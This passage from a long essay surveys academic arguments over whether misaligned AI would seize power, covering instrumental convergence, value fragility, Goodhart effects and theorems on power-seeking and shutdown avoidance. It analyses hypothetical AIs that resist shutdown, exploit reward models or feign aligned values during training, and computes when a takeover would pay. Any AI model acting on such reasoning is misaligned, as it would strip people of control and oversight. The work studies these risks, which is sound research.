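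Thorstad argues that proponents have not shown that AIs would go as far as a takeover. He separates three claims that often go together under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Power and similar things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
3. Those agents would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

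He calls these Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the argument's defenders mostly support Goal Realization.

Thorstad uses himself as an example of the gap between finding something useful and being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hoping for a monthly paycheck, as he does, is far more common than being willing to commit a robbery, and hardly anybody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

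He applies the same reasoning to AIs with faulty goals. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would have an unintended goal, but that would not make it dangerous. Thorstad describes two faults that would be serious enough to do so. An AI might care much too little about human disempowerment, so that *H* in the comparison above is too small. Or it might value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the disempowerment, so that the gain from winning is larger than *H*. He argues that nobody has shown that either fault is likely, and he thinks that mathematical proofs about power-seeking have not supplied the missing argument.

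The values that stop Thorstad in the bank example are human ones. A person who cared only about money would have no scruples about the robbery and would consider only the chance of getting caught. If an AI's goal really has no place for people, as the arbitrary-goal version assumes, then the AI lacks all the values that stop Thorstad. His example therefore shows that proponents have to argue separately that an AI would lack such scruples, because the usefulness of power cannot establish this. It does not show that an AI without them would be safe.

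### Whether a takeover needs extreme motives

Thorstad writes that AIs would have to be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they accept the disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power. A chess program is already that unconcerned, since its calculations don't include its opponent's survival. The requirement sounds extreme because complete unconcern for others is rare among people. The arbitrary-goal version of the argument requires the same unconcern in a far more powerful system, but it doesn't require an unusual desire for power.

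A weak motive can be enough when an action has few downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use this point in *Misalignment or misuse?* to answer the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. They summarize him as arguing that one should compare extreme power-seeking with its alternatives, and that extreme amounts of power do not generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts. An attempt to disempower humanity also has expected downsides, and a well-informed AI would not try if these outweighed the benefits.

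Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI sufficiently superior to people should find the attempt to gain power easy and so need few resources for it. They also distinguish goals with limits in time and space, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure. Extreme power plausibly serves many open-ended goals better than moderate power. An AI could also seek power while pursuing its goal in more direct ways. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also look after their health in other ways.

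Their reply depends heavily on how much more capable the AI is than people. In the table, an AI with an open-ended goal needs only a 10% chance of winning, but one with an easily satisfied goal needs 99%. A system vastly more capable than people might meet both thresholds, while one only slightly more capable might meet neither. Sharadin's objection is therefore much stronger for the first systems to surpass people than for a superintelligence.

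Yudkowsky and Soares think that having many competing values would make the problem worse, rather than let an AI escape it as Thorstad does. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but will stop seeking oxygen once there is enough. If the diver also wants to make the world better, they could keep finding ways to do so for a very long time, so the two wishes together can never be completely satisfied. An AI might likewise meet most of its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the one remaining goal.

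Thorstad and his opponents each describe a real effect, and their disagreement is largely about training. Each additional value is another chance for an AI to have an open-ended goal, but also another chance for it to have a reason to leave people alone. If the values come from an enormous range of possibilities unconnected to people, few will protect anyone, while many will give the AI some use for more resources. If they come from training on human writing and feedback, they could easily include honesty or respect for rules.

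A value that protects people may still be outweighed by other values. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees. Many people care about them and some work hard to save them, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, but people destroy their habitat to get land and wood, because enough people are indifferent to chimpanzees or care more about other things. The example supports the claim that ordinary motives can do terrible damage. It also shows that some concern can make a difference, since people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees.

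Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider an AI that has no consistent goal, just competing habits triggered by different situations. They reply that a generally capable AI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that a planner would notice how useful power is. Even an AI that doesn't plan could have acquired dangerous habits, because training reinforces whatever proves useful. But noticing that power is useful establishes only the first of Thorstad's claims. Grace can imagine an AI that plans shrewdly for Walmart's profits and never considers manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because people who run supermarkets don't behave that way.

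Human behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following Carlsmith, find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, while Thorstad thinks that most would not want to. Yudkowsky rightly points out that few people have ever had such an offer, so their lack of interest is weak evidence that they would refuse one. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares describe asking people who claim to have no great ambitions what they would do with a friendly genie that reliably grants wishes and warns of side effects, and whether somebody could talk them into considering wiping out malaria. Many people probably would want to make a change that large if it were easy. But someone who would wish to wipe out malaria could still refuse to rule everyone.

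### Trade and coexistence

An AI might gain more by dealing with people than by fighting them. Grace expects this of systems only somewhat more capable than a person, because people get most of their power from the knowledge, tools and cooperation that their societies have built up. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI in this position has no more reason to build a private stock of technology than a household does today. It would do better to sell its work, and if the wages went to its owners, it would not build up savings either.

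This makes *C* high and *p* low in the comparison, so the AI does better by coexisting. Grace's point is a good reason to doubt that the first somewhat superhuman AI would attack at once, but it doesn't show that coexistence would last, and she allows that AIs might take power in the long run as they became more capable.

Some people hope that trade would last regardless, because of the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. The law shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

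| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will keep living on their land. If Freedonia could replace them with equally skilled workers of its own, those workers could make 75 hot dogs in the 45 hours that the Sylvanians worked, and Freedonia could keep all the hot dogs. An AI that can copy itself has no shortage of workers. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. Comparative advantage did not protect them when cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth as much as the hay it ate.

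So economics does not guarantee peaceful trade. Conquest could still be worse than trade, because Freedonia would first have to win a war that might cost more than the hot dogs are worth.

People might also offer something that is hard to replace. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that an AI could lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar suggestion by arguing that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy. They also point out that in chess, a person and a computer playing together do worse than the computer alone. Chess is a narrow case, but it is hard to argue that people will stay useful forever, since they would have to remain a better use of resources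 than anything a superintelligence could build.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to spare them, even though the universe has plenty of room and sparing them would take little energy. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up the energy, so it matters a great deal whether its goal includes them at all.

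However, the sunlight is a poor motive for starting a war. If the AI would lose everything if defeated, even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing would be too high for a gain of 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky's calculation fits a later stage, when people can no longer resist and taking their sunlight carries no risk. Before that, an AI would have stronger reasons to act, because people could shut it down or build a rival, and it would need Earth's resources to reach any others. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI content with a few solar systems might make Earth uninhabitable, because Earth is where it starts.

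The reasoning changes if several AIs have similar powers. Bostrom notes that rivals may already hold the resources an AI wants, and he admits that nobody fully understands how uncertainty about rivals would affect its plans. The AIs might therefore have to bargain with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a group to divide the resources among themselves and keep newcomers out. People would get a share only if they could make the group worse off for excluding them, or if one of the AIs cared what happened to them.

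## How close to human values a goal must be

In the arbitrary-goal version of the argument, the AI's goal gives no weight to people. But an AI that learned from human writing and feedback might end up with a goal that is human in some respects and not in others. If such goals are as bad as an arbitrary one, such as maximizing paperclips, then even a small mistake in stating human values would be catastrophic, and it hardly matters which version of the argument is right. If they are mostly safe, people could survive small mistakes, and anyone making the argument has to show that developers will make large ones.

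### Values without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He is answering readers who would happily leave the future to strange beings with goals of their own. He would welcome strange beings too, but he thinks a goal unconnected to human values is far more likely to produce something dull than something wonderfully alien.

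Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might work out the single best experience and replay it forever. A second mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He claims that more than one value would be fatal to leave out on its own, but not that every value would be.

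Human boredom demands novelty even after novelty has stopped being useful. Yudkowsky regards it as a peculiarity of human evolution that most possible minds would not share. Variety can be useful to any intelligent mind, and someone who has just moved to a new city should try several restaurants. But a person who cared only about getting the best dinner would stop exploring once another experiment was likely to lose more than it gained, and would then eat at the same place for life.

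Yudkowsky's later statement of the idea, in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, distinguishes fragility from complexity, which was the subject of the Outcome Pump essay. Values are fragile if small errors in describing them destroy most of the value. If a complete description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. Many complex things are not fragile. A photograph, for example, is still recognisable after losing 5% of its pixels. Yudkowsky thinks at least some parts of human values are more like a password, which is useless with one wrong character.

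Training on examples might not supply the missing 50 bytes. For instance, if every happy life in the examples belongs to a conscious person, nothing in them shows that consciousness is part of what makes those lives good.

### A worthless future and a takeover

The boredom example supports the claim that a future optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth little to humans. People often confuse this with the claim that an AI with slightly wrong values would seize control. The example can't support the second claim, because it starts with a mind that already runs the universe. Carlsmith separated the two claims in 2024 and found that the connection between them depends on how easy a takeover would be.

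Suppose that a superintelligence could take over with almost no effort or risk, and that a future run by people would give it 99% of what it wants. It would still gain the last 1% by taking control. It would also have so many routes to power that it could probably find one that avoided whatever it disliked doing to people. Nearly human values would therefore do little to prevent the takeover. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies even to an AI with perfect values, which might take control to do good. The exception would be an AI that objected to takeovers as such, perhaps because it valued fairness or legitimate government.

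When a takeover would be risky, fragility matters for a reason that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss. If people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find theirs worthless too. This affects the earlier comparison between coexistence (*C*), a successful takeover (*W*) and a failed one (*L*). Again with invented numbers:

| How the AI rates a future run by people | *C* | *W* | *L* | Break-even chance of winning |
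|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost worthless | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Almost ideal | 99 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Almost ideal, and people would still build most of it after defeating the AI | 99 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

If values are fragile, an AI with nearly human values belongs in the first row and would gamble on a very small chance of success. Otherwise, it belongs in one of the other two rows, and very little concern for people would be enough to deter it from a takeover. If it counted the harm of a takeover as a loss of just one point on the same scale, it would gain nothing even if it were certain to win.

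The first row assumes that the AI cares about what people eventually do with the future. Carlsmith points out that an AI with shorter-term concerns might be content with human control, because people would not optimise the world very hard within the period it cared about.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

The usual explanation of why slightly wrong values would have such bad results is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Carlsmith sets it out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two standards may agree about every familiar option, but a powerful optimiser searches far more options than anyone has considered, and the standards may not agree about those. If the agreement breaks down completely, the best option by the wrong standard is no better than a random one by the right standard. A random arrangement of matter contains nothing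 that people value, so a future chosen this way wouldn't either. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement would break down.

Suppose each option has a true value *V* and receives a score *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error. *V* and *X* are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and about 95% of cases within 2 of zero. An optimiser picks an option that scores 6. Only about one option in 90,000 scores that high. Since value and error follow the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected true value is 3. The option is on average half as good as its score suggests, but it is still excellent, and a higher score would mean a higher expected true value.

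The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much less rare than under a bell curve. Financial returns behave in this way. The last column below keeps the same true values but draws the error from a standard Cauchy distribution, a common heavy-tailed example:

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
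| 6 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, choosing options with higher scores gives worse results. A true value of 20 is practically impossible here, but an error of 20 or more occurs about 1.6% of the time, so nearly every option that scores 20 has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. If an optimiser accepts only options above some score, and the error is heavy-tailed, the expected true value of what it accepts falls back to the average of all options as the required score rises. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent, that true value has a finite average, that extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, and that the error meets a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails. If the error is independent but has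 light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means only that optimising does no better than the average outcome. How bad that is depends on the average. For a language model, the average is an ordinary answer from the model before this stage of training, which does no great harm, but for a superintelligence choosing among all possible arrangements of matter, the average arrangement contains no people. The theorem implies fragility for the superintelligence only if the AI's errors about value have the shape the theorem assumes.

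As a safeguard, developers who train a language model on human feedback often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues show that if the rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no penalty by behaving as before nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score.

They then tested two publicly available reward models, the systems that score answers during this training. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched for text with unusually high scores. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This would be reassuring if the errors were also independent of true value, but the researchers doubt they are. Earlier work found that training too hard against small reward models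 eventually made answers worse, which independent, light-tailed errors would not explain.

One of their counterexamples shows how much it matters that errors are independent of true value. Suppose a score is exactly right except for mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, where it has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero and have light tails. However, an excellent option can score 20 only if its true value is 20, while a mediocre one needs an error of at least 19, which is far more likely. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre options. An AI that picks the highest-scoring option could be right about nearly everything that matters and still choose badly, if its few mistakes produce the highest scores.

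### Faces and other people

Grace doubts that training would produce mistakes like the missing boredom. She points out that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet image generators trained on photographs seldom leave out noses. She shows eight computer-generated faces, which she did not select for quality, and all of them look ordinary, though she says she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a network that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

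She also finds it hard to describe a value system that would be disastrous yet close enough to human values for training to produce it by accident. For instance, an AI might value satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy, but it is not obvious why that would ruin the future. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share human values during training, since its real goal could be almost anything.

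Soares replied that he would be persuaded when the image that a network scores as *most* face-like looks human. Image generators produce typical faces, but an optimiser selects the image with the highest score. A network may sort ordinary photographs very well and still give its top score to a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face. Defenders of Grace's analogy answered that people don't use image generators this way, and that a generator asked for its single most typical face produces a normal one.

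The two sides describe different kinds of system. Grace's analogy works well for an AI that imitates what considerate people would do, since it resembles the generator, while an AI that searches for whichever plan its learned values rate highest is in the position Soares describes. Developers have reasons to want the second kind, since a typical human plan for curing a disease may not be good enough. But developers can also limit the search to plans that people would recognise as reasonable, and a small error matters less when the search is less extreme.

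Grace also argues that human values cover a range. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, so an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to somebody else. Carlsmith uses this variation to challenge the fragility argument, which sets no limit on how small a fatal difference in values can be. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree about most everyday questions. But if each group could remake the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also has friends who would accept a future of endless repetition, or of experiences with no connection to reality, and on Yudkowsky's account those friends would destroy everything of value.

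If the argument is taken to its limit, people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves a year from now, since a book or a love affair might have slightly altered their values. Carlsmith does not accept this, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Someone who agrees with him needs to explain why differences between people are tolerable when similar differences between people and AIs are not. One possible explanation is that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient assumption that nobody has defended.

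Another possible reason is that no person has ever had the power to remake everything. The rest of humanity is billions of times more powerful than a completely selfish person and has very different values, yet other people mostly leave that person alone because of laws and moral norms. It is harder to say whether dividing power among many AIs would help. Carlsmith considers a case where each AI takes a share of the universe and optimises it separately, which might produce paperclips in one place and staples in another.

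### Motives that can be strange

Another response accepts that values are fragile but denies that developers need to get them right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants that if an AI with long-term goals optimised the world extremely hard, the future would be worth almost nothing to people unless the AI's values were exactly right. He also finds it quite plausible that current methods produce rather alien motives. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that such AIs can do so despite much larger errors in their motives.

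The motives that matter most in such an AI are about its own actions. It has to reject any option that involves resisting shutdown or seizing power, whatever the results. Carlsmith compares this to a person with a strict rule against lying, who will not lie now even to prevent five lies later. Like the conduct goals discussed earlier, such a rule gives the AI no reason to gather power. The rule only has to lead to the right choice in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, with the abilities it actually has.

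Carlsmith compares AIs to programs that classify images. Specially altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool these programs, so they evidently don't process images as people do, but many are reliable enough to use. An AI might likewise recognise forbidden actions in a thoroughly inhuman way and still reject nearly all of those it encountered.

A problem arises when developers also want the AI to pursue a long-term result, as they sometimes will. Suppose someone tells an AI to make money without breaking the law. The more thoroughly it searches for profitable plans, the more likely it is to find an illegal one that its own idea of the law wrongly allows. The search favours such plans, much as choosing the highest score favours options with large errors. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He also accepts that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to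 predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still keep from most of the dangerous options. A rule with some gaps might be enough for those systems. Such a rule is much less reassuring for an AI that can choose among thousands of workable routes to power, because it would have to block every one.

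### Caring a little

Even an AI that did take control might not kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because sparing them would take so little of its resources. If the AI valued human survival as much as a billionth of the Sun's output, then leaving Earth its sunlight would, by Yudkowsky's figures, mean giving up less than half that amount.

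Under this argument, training needs to instill much less than full human values. The AI in Yudkowsky's boredom example lacks only one part of human values, and that is enough to ruin the future. Christiano's AI could have almost all of those values wrong, as long as it cared a little about people. It would not need to understand the value of novelty if it left people free to seek novelty for themselves.

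Soares replied that an AI that cares slightly about people might not do so in a way they would welcome. An AI could learn the wrong idea of what caring about people means. It might care that human minds exist and keep recordings of them, or care that people are content and drug them. This problem remains even though sparing people would take few resources. An AI that gives people only a billionth of its resources would still have reason to satisfy its concern using as little as possible, and keeping a living population on an intact planet might take more than the alternatives.

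Carlsmith adds that the concern must be strong enough to affect what the AI does, since a person could wish every ant well and never act on it. The AI must also know how to help, and aim at what people themselves want without adding its own improvements. Finally, what people want must take fairly few resources, or a tiny share will not satisfy them.

Christiano's argument therefore depends on an AI having concern for people that respects their own wishes. This is still much easier to achieve than a complete copy of human values, and an AI trained on human writing has at least been trained on many examples of such concern. But people spared by an AI would live on whatever terms it allowed. Slight concern for people would make extinction less likely, but it would not prevent humans from permanently losing control, which also counts as a catastrophe in the argument for catastrophe by default.

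## What the mathematical results prove

Some researchers have turned parts of both versions of the argument into theorems. A theorem makes its assumptions explicit, but it can't settle how likely catastrophe is, because someone still has to check whether real AI systems meet those assumptions. The results about power and shutdown bear on the arbitrary-goal version, since they cover most goals an agent could have. The results about incomplete objectives bear on the misspecified-values version, and a paper from March 2026 covers both versions.

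### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states and each action determines the next state, or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

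A toy case illustrates the main idea. An agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* other permanent outcomes. It cares about the long run, so it chooses the outcome with the highest reward. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest. Because *n* of those outcomes require staying on, staying on is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% when *n* is 9.

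The theorem itself doesn't need random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the ten outcomes in the toy case have rewards from 1 to 10, the 10 lands on an outcome that requires staying on in nine-tenths of the rearrangements. For a much wider class of environments, they prove a weaker statement:

*N*(stay on) ≥ *N*(shutdown).

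Here *N*(stay on) is the number of rearrangements for which only staying on is optimal, and *N*(shutdown) is the number for which only shutdown is. This holds for every reward function, provided that:

- the number of states is finite, and the agent can see which state it is in
- the agent's policy is optimal for its average reward over an unlimited future
- shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave
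- the agent could otherwise remain for good in at least one other state

If there are at least two such other states, the inequality is strict for some reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

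The long time horizon matters. If the agent in the toy case cares only about the next state, it compares shutdown with the one state it would enter by staying on. If both rewards come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either. This agrees with the informal point that short-lived goals give an agent little reason to preserve itself.

The word "most" needs care too, because it refers to a count of rearrangements and not to how often developers would produce each one. Suppose that training makes half of all agents rank shutdown above everything else, while the other half still have random goals. With nine other outcomes, only 45% of agents now prefer to stay on. More generally, if a share *s* of agents rank shutdown first, the figure is (1 − *s*) × *n*/(*n* + 1):

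| Outcomes available by staying on | All goals random | Half of agents rank shutdown first | 99% rank shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 50% | 1.0% |

Adding outcomes beyond the first few hardly changes the figures, but training can bring them close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no probability for real systems unless we know which goals training makes likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The toy case also leaves out requests to shut down. Developers want an agent that works until somebody asks it to stop, since one that always preferred shutdown would be useless.

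### From keeping options open to taking power

Thorstad argues that this theorem does not support the strongest of his three claims, that AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. As he describes the model, power is an agent's ability to reach valuable states later, and the result is a tendency to keep options open, which is far short of disempowering humanity. The toy agent avoids shutdown, but the model contains no people to harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

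The position with the most power by their measure can also differ from the one most agents would choose. They define a position's power as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. A very large gain under a few reward functions can raise that average even if there is no gain under most of them. They give an example of an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

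Gallow's 2024 paper raises a different objection. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful, but only by definition. Gallow and Thorstad both argue that nobody has yet given a good enough reason to think that AIs would seek power, but neither claims to have shown that they would not.

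Tarsney tries to state the claim in a form that is true and not empty. He represents an agent's options as lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He then asks what a "random agent" would choose. Such an agent maximises its expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no pattern of preferences and almost never leaves the agent indifferent to everything. He compares two positions, A and B, in four ways:

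| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, with room to go further in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A would offer more than B if some outcomes swapped labels | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A would offer more, with room in every direction, if some outcomes swapped labels | Is more likely to choose A |

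The proofs for the first two rows are short, but the results have some use. Survival beats destruction by the test in the first row, because a surviving agent can do nothing, or nearly nothing, just as a destroyed one would, and it has other options too. Free information passes a similar test, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. The results also imply that an agent may give something up or take some risk to reach a more powerful position.

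But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it may be that none of the four comparisons applies. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two abilities. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and is indifferent among the rest is sure to avoid it with the veto, but avoids it only five times in six with the boost. An agent that wants one particular outcome gets it half the time with the boost, but only a third of the time with the veto.

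Neither ability gives more power in a sense that would predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices. Instrumental convergence is therefore partly true, but in many situations it predicts nothing without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

Instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximises expected utility can be in no better position than this, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. How much risk the agent would take to get such power depends on how well it could do without it.

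An invented case shows the effect. Suppose there are 99 possible outcomes, and the agent's utilities for them are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *k* such outcomes is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. An agent that takes control can choose among all 99, which is worth 0.99. One that tries and fails has no choice and gets 0.5 on average. For an agent whose utilities match these averages, the earlier formula for the break-even chance of winning, (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*), gives:

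| Outcomes the agent can choose among while it coexists with people | Value of coexisting | Break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 82% |

An agent with no influence has nothing to lose, so it would try to gain power however small its chance of success. An agent with equally random goals that can already choose among nine outcomes would need a good chance of winning before it tried. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may have little predictive power in a world like today's, where many parties hold power and none can hope to get close to all of it.

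Power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense, either. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Parties compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI with a non-human goal would probably want different things than people do, but the theorems don't prove this.

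In these results, random goals represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Tarsney says explicitly that he has given no reason to think actual AIs' goals will be anything like random. He also says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about. By that standard, the drop from 90% to 45% in the toy case is not very reassuring.

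### Leaving something out of the objective

The misspecified-values version of the argument doesn't need any of this mathematics of power. Russell warned that an AI will often sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves under what conditions he was right.

In their model, people care about *L* features of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources prevent all the features from increasing together. A robot pursues a proxy, which is an objective that includes only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*. Each feature *k* has a lowest possible level, *b*<sub>*k*</sub>. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state *s*, then

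*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = *b*<sub>*k*</sub> for every feature *k* that the proxy leaves out.

The proof is short. If a left-out feature were still above its lowest level, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts, so the state would not be the best one by the robot's standard.

For example, suppose a robot divides a budget of 10 between *a* and *b*. People value the result at √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either feature adds less value. An even split gives 4.47. A robot that maximises *a* alone spends all 10 on it and gives people 3.16, about 29% less. If the robot starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 and gradually shifts spending towards *a*, the value to people rises from 4 to 4.47 and then falls to 3.16, so someone who checked early would think that the proxy was working well.

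The loss in this example is limited because *b* can't fall below zero and people still enjoy *a*. It would be different if they could not do without *b*, as with food and water. The last column below values the same splits at ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

| *a* | *b* | √*a* + √*b* | ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
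| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Falls without limit |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a general condition for arbitrarily large losses. For every level of utility *u*, the set of achievable states worth at least *u* must be compact. Roughly, this means that continued change in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than *u*. If the condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising any proxy that leaves it out will eventually push utility below *u*. Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds.

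If the condition fails, an incomplete objective can be harmless. Suppose people value *a* + *b* and don't mind which they get. Every way of spending the budget is then worth 10, so the robot that maximises *a* does no damage. The theorem therefore shows that omissions are harmful when people need some of everything, not that every omission is harmful.

The robot in this model never resists shutdown, deceives anyone or acquires anything beyond its budget, so the result does not depend on instrumental convergence. But the model gives the robot control of the resources from the start. A real AI could deprive people of something they need only if they had put it in charge of that thing or it had taken charge itself. For a worldwide catastrophe, the misspecified-values version must therefore also assume either that people hand over control of a great deal or that the AI has a reason to take it.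 The second assumption relies on instrumental convergence.

A small error in the objective can supply that reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that mistakenly gives a little reward for something that is only useful as a means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100, but each round trip takes 10,000 steps, so the average is 0.01 per step. If the proxy gives even 0.02 for every step the agent spends at the means, the agent earns more by staying there and never going on to the goal. Human judges could easily make this mistake, because they may reward an action for the good results that usually follow it. If the means were money or control, a slightly misspecified objective would produce an agent that sought power for its own sake. How often real reward functions contain such errors is a separate question.

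### One scale for both versions

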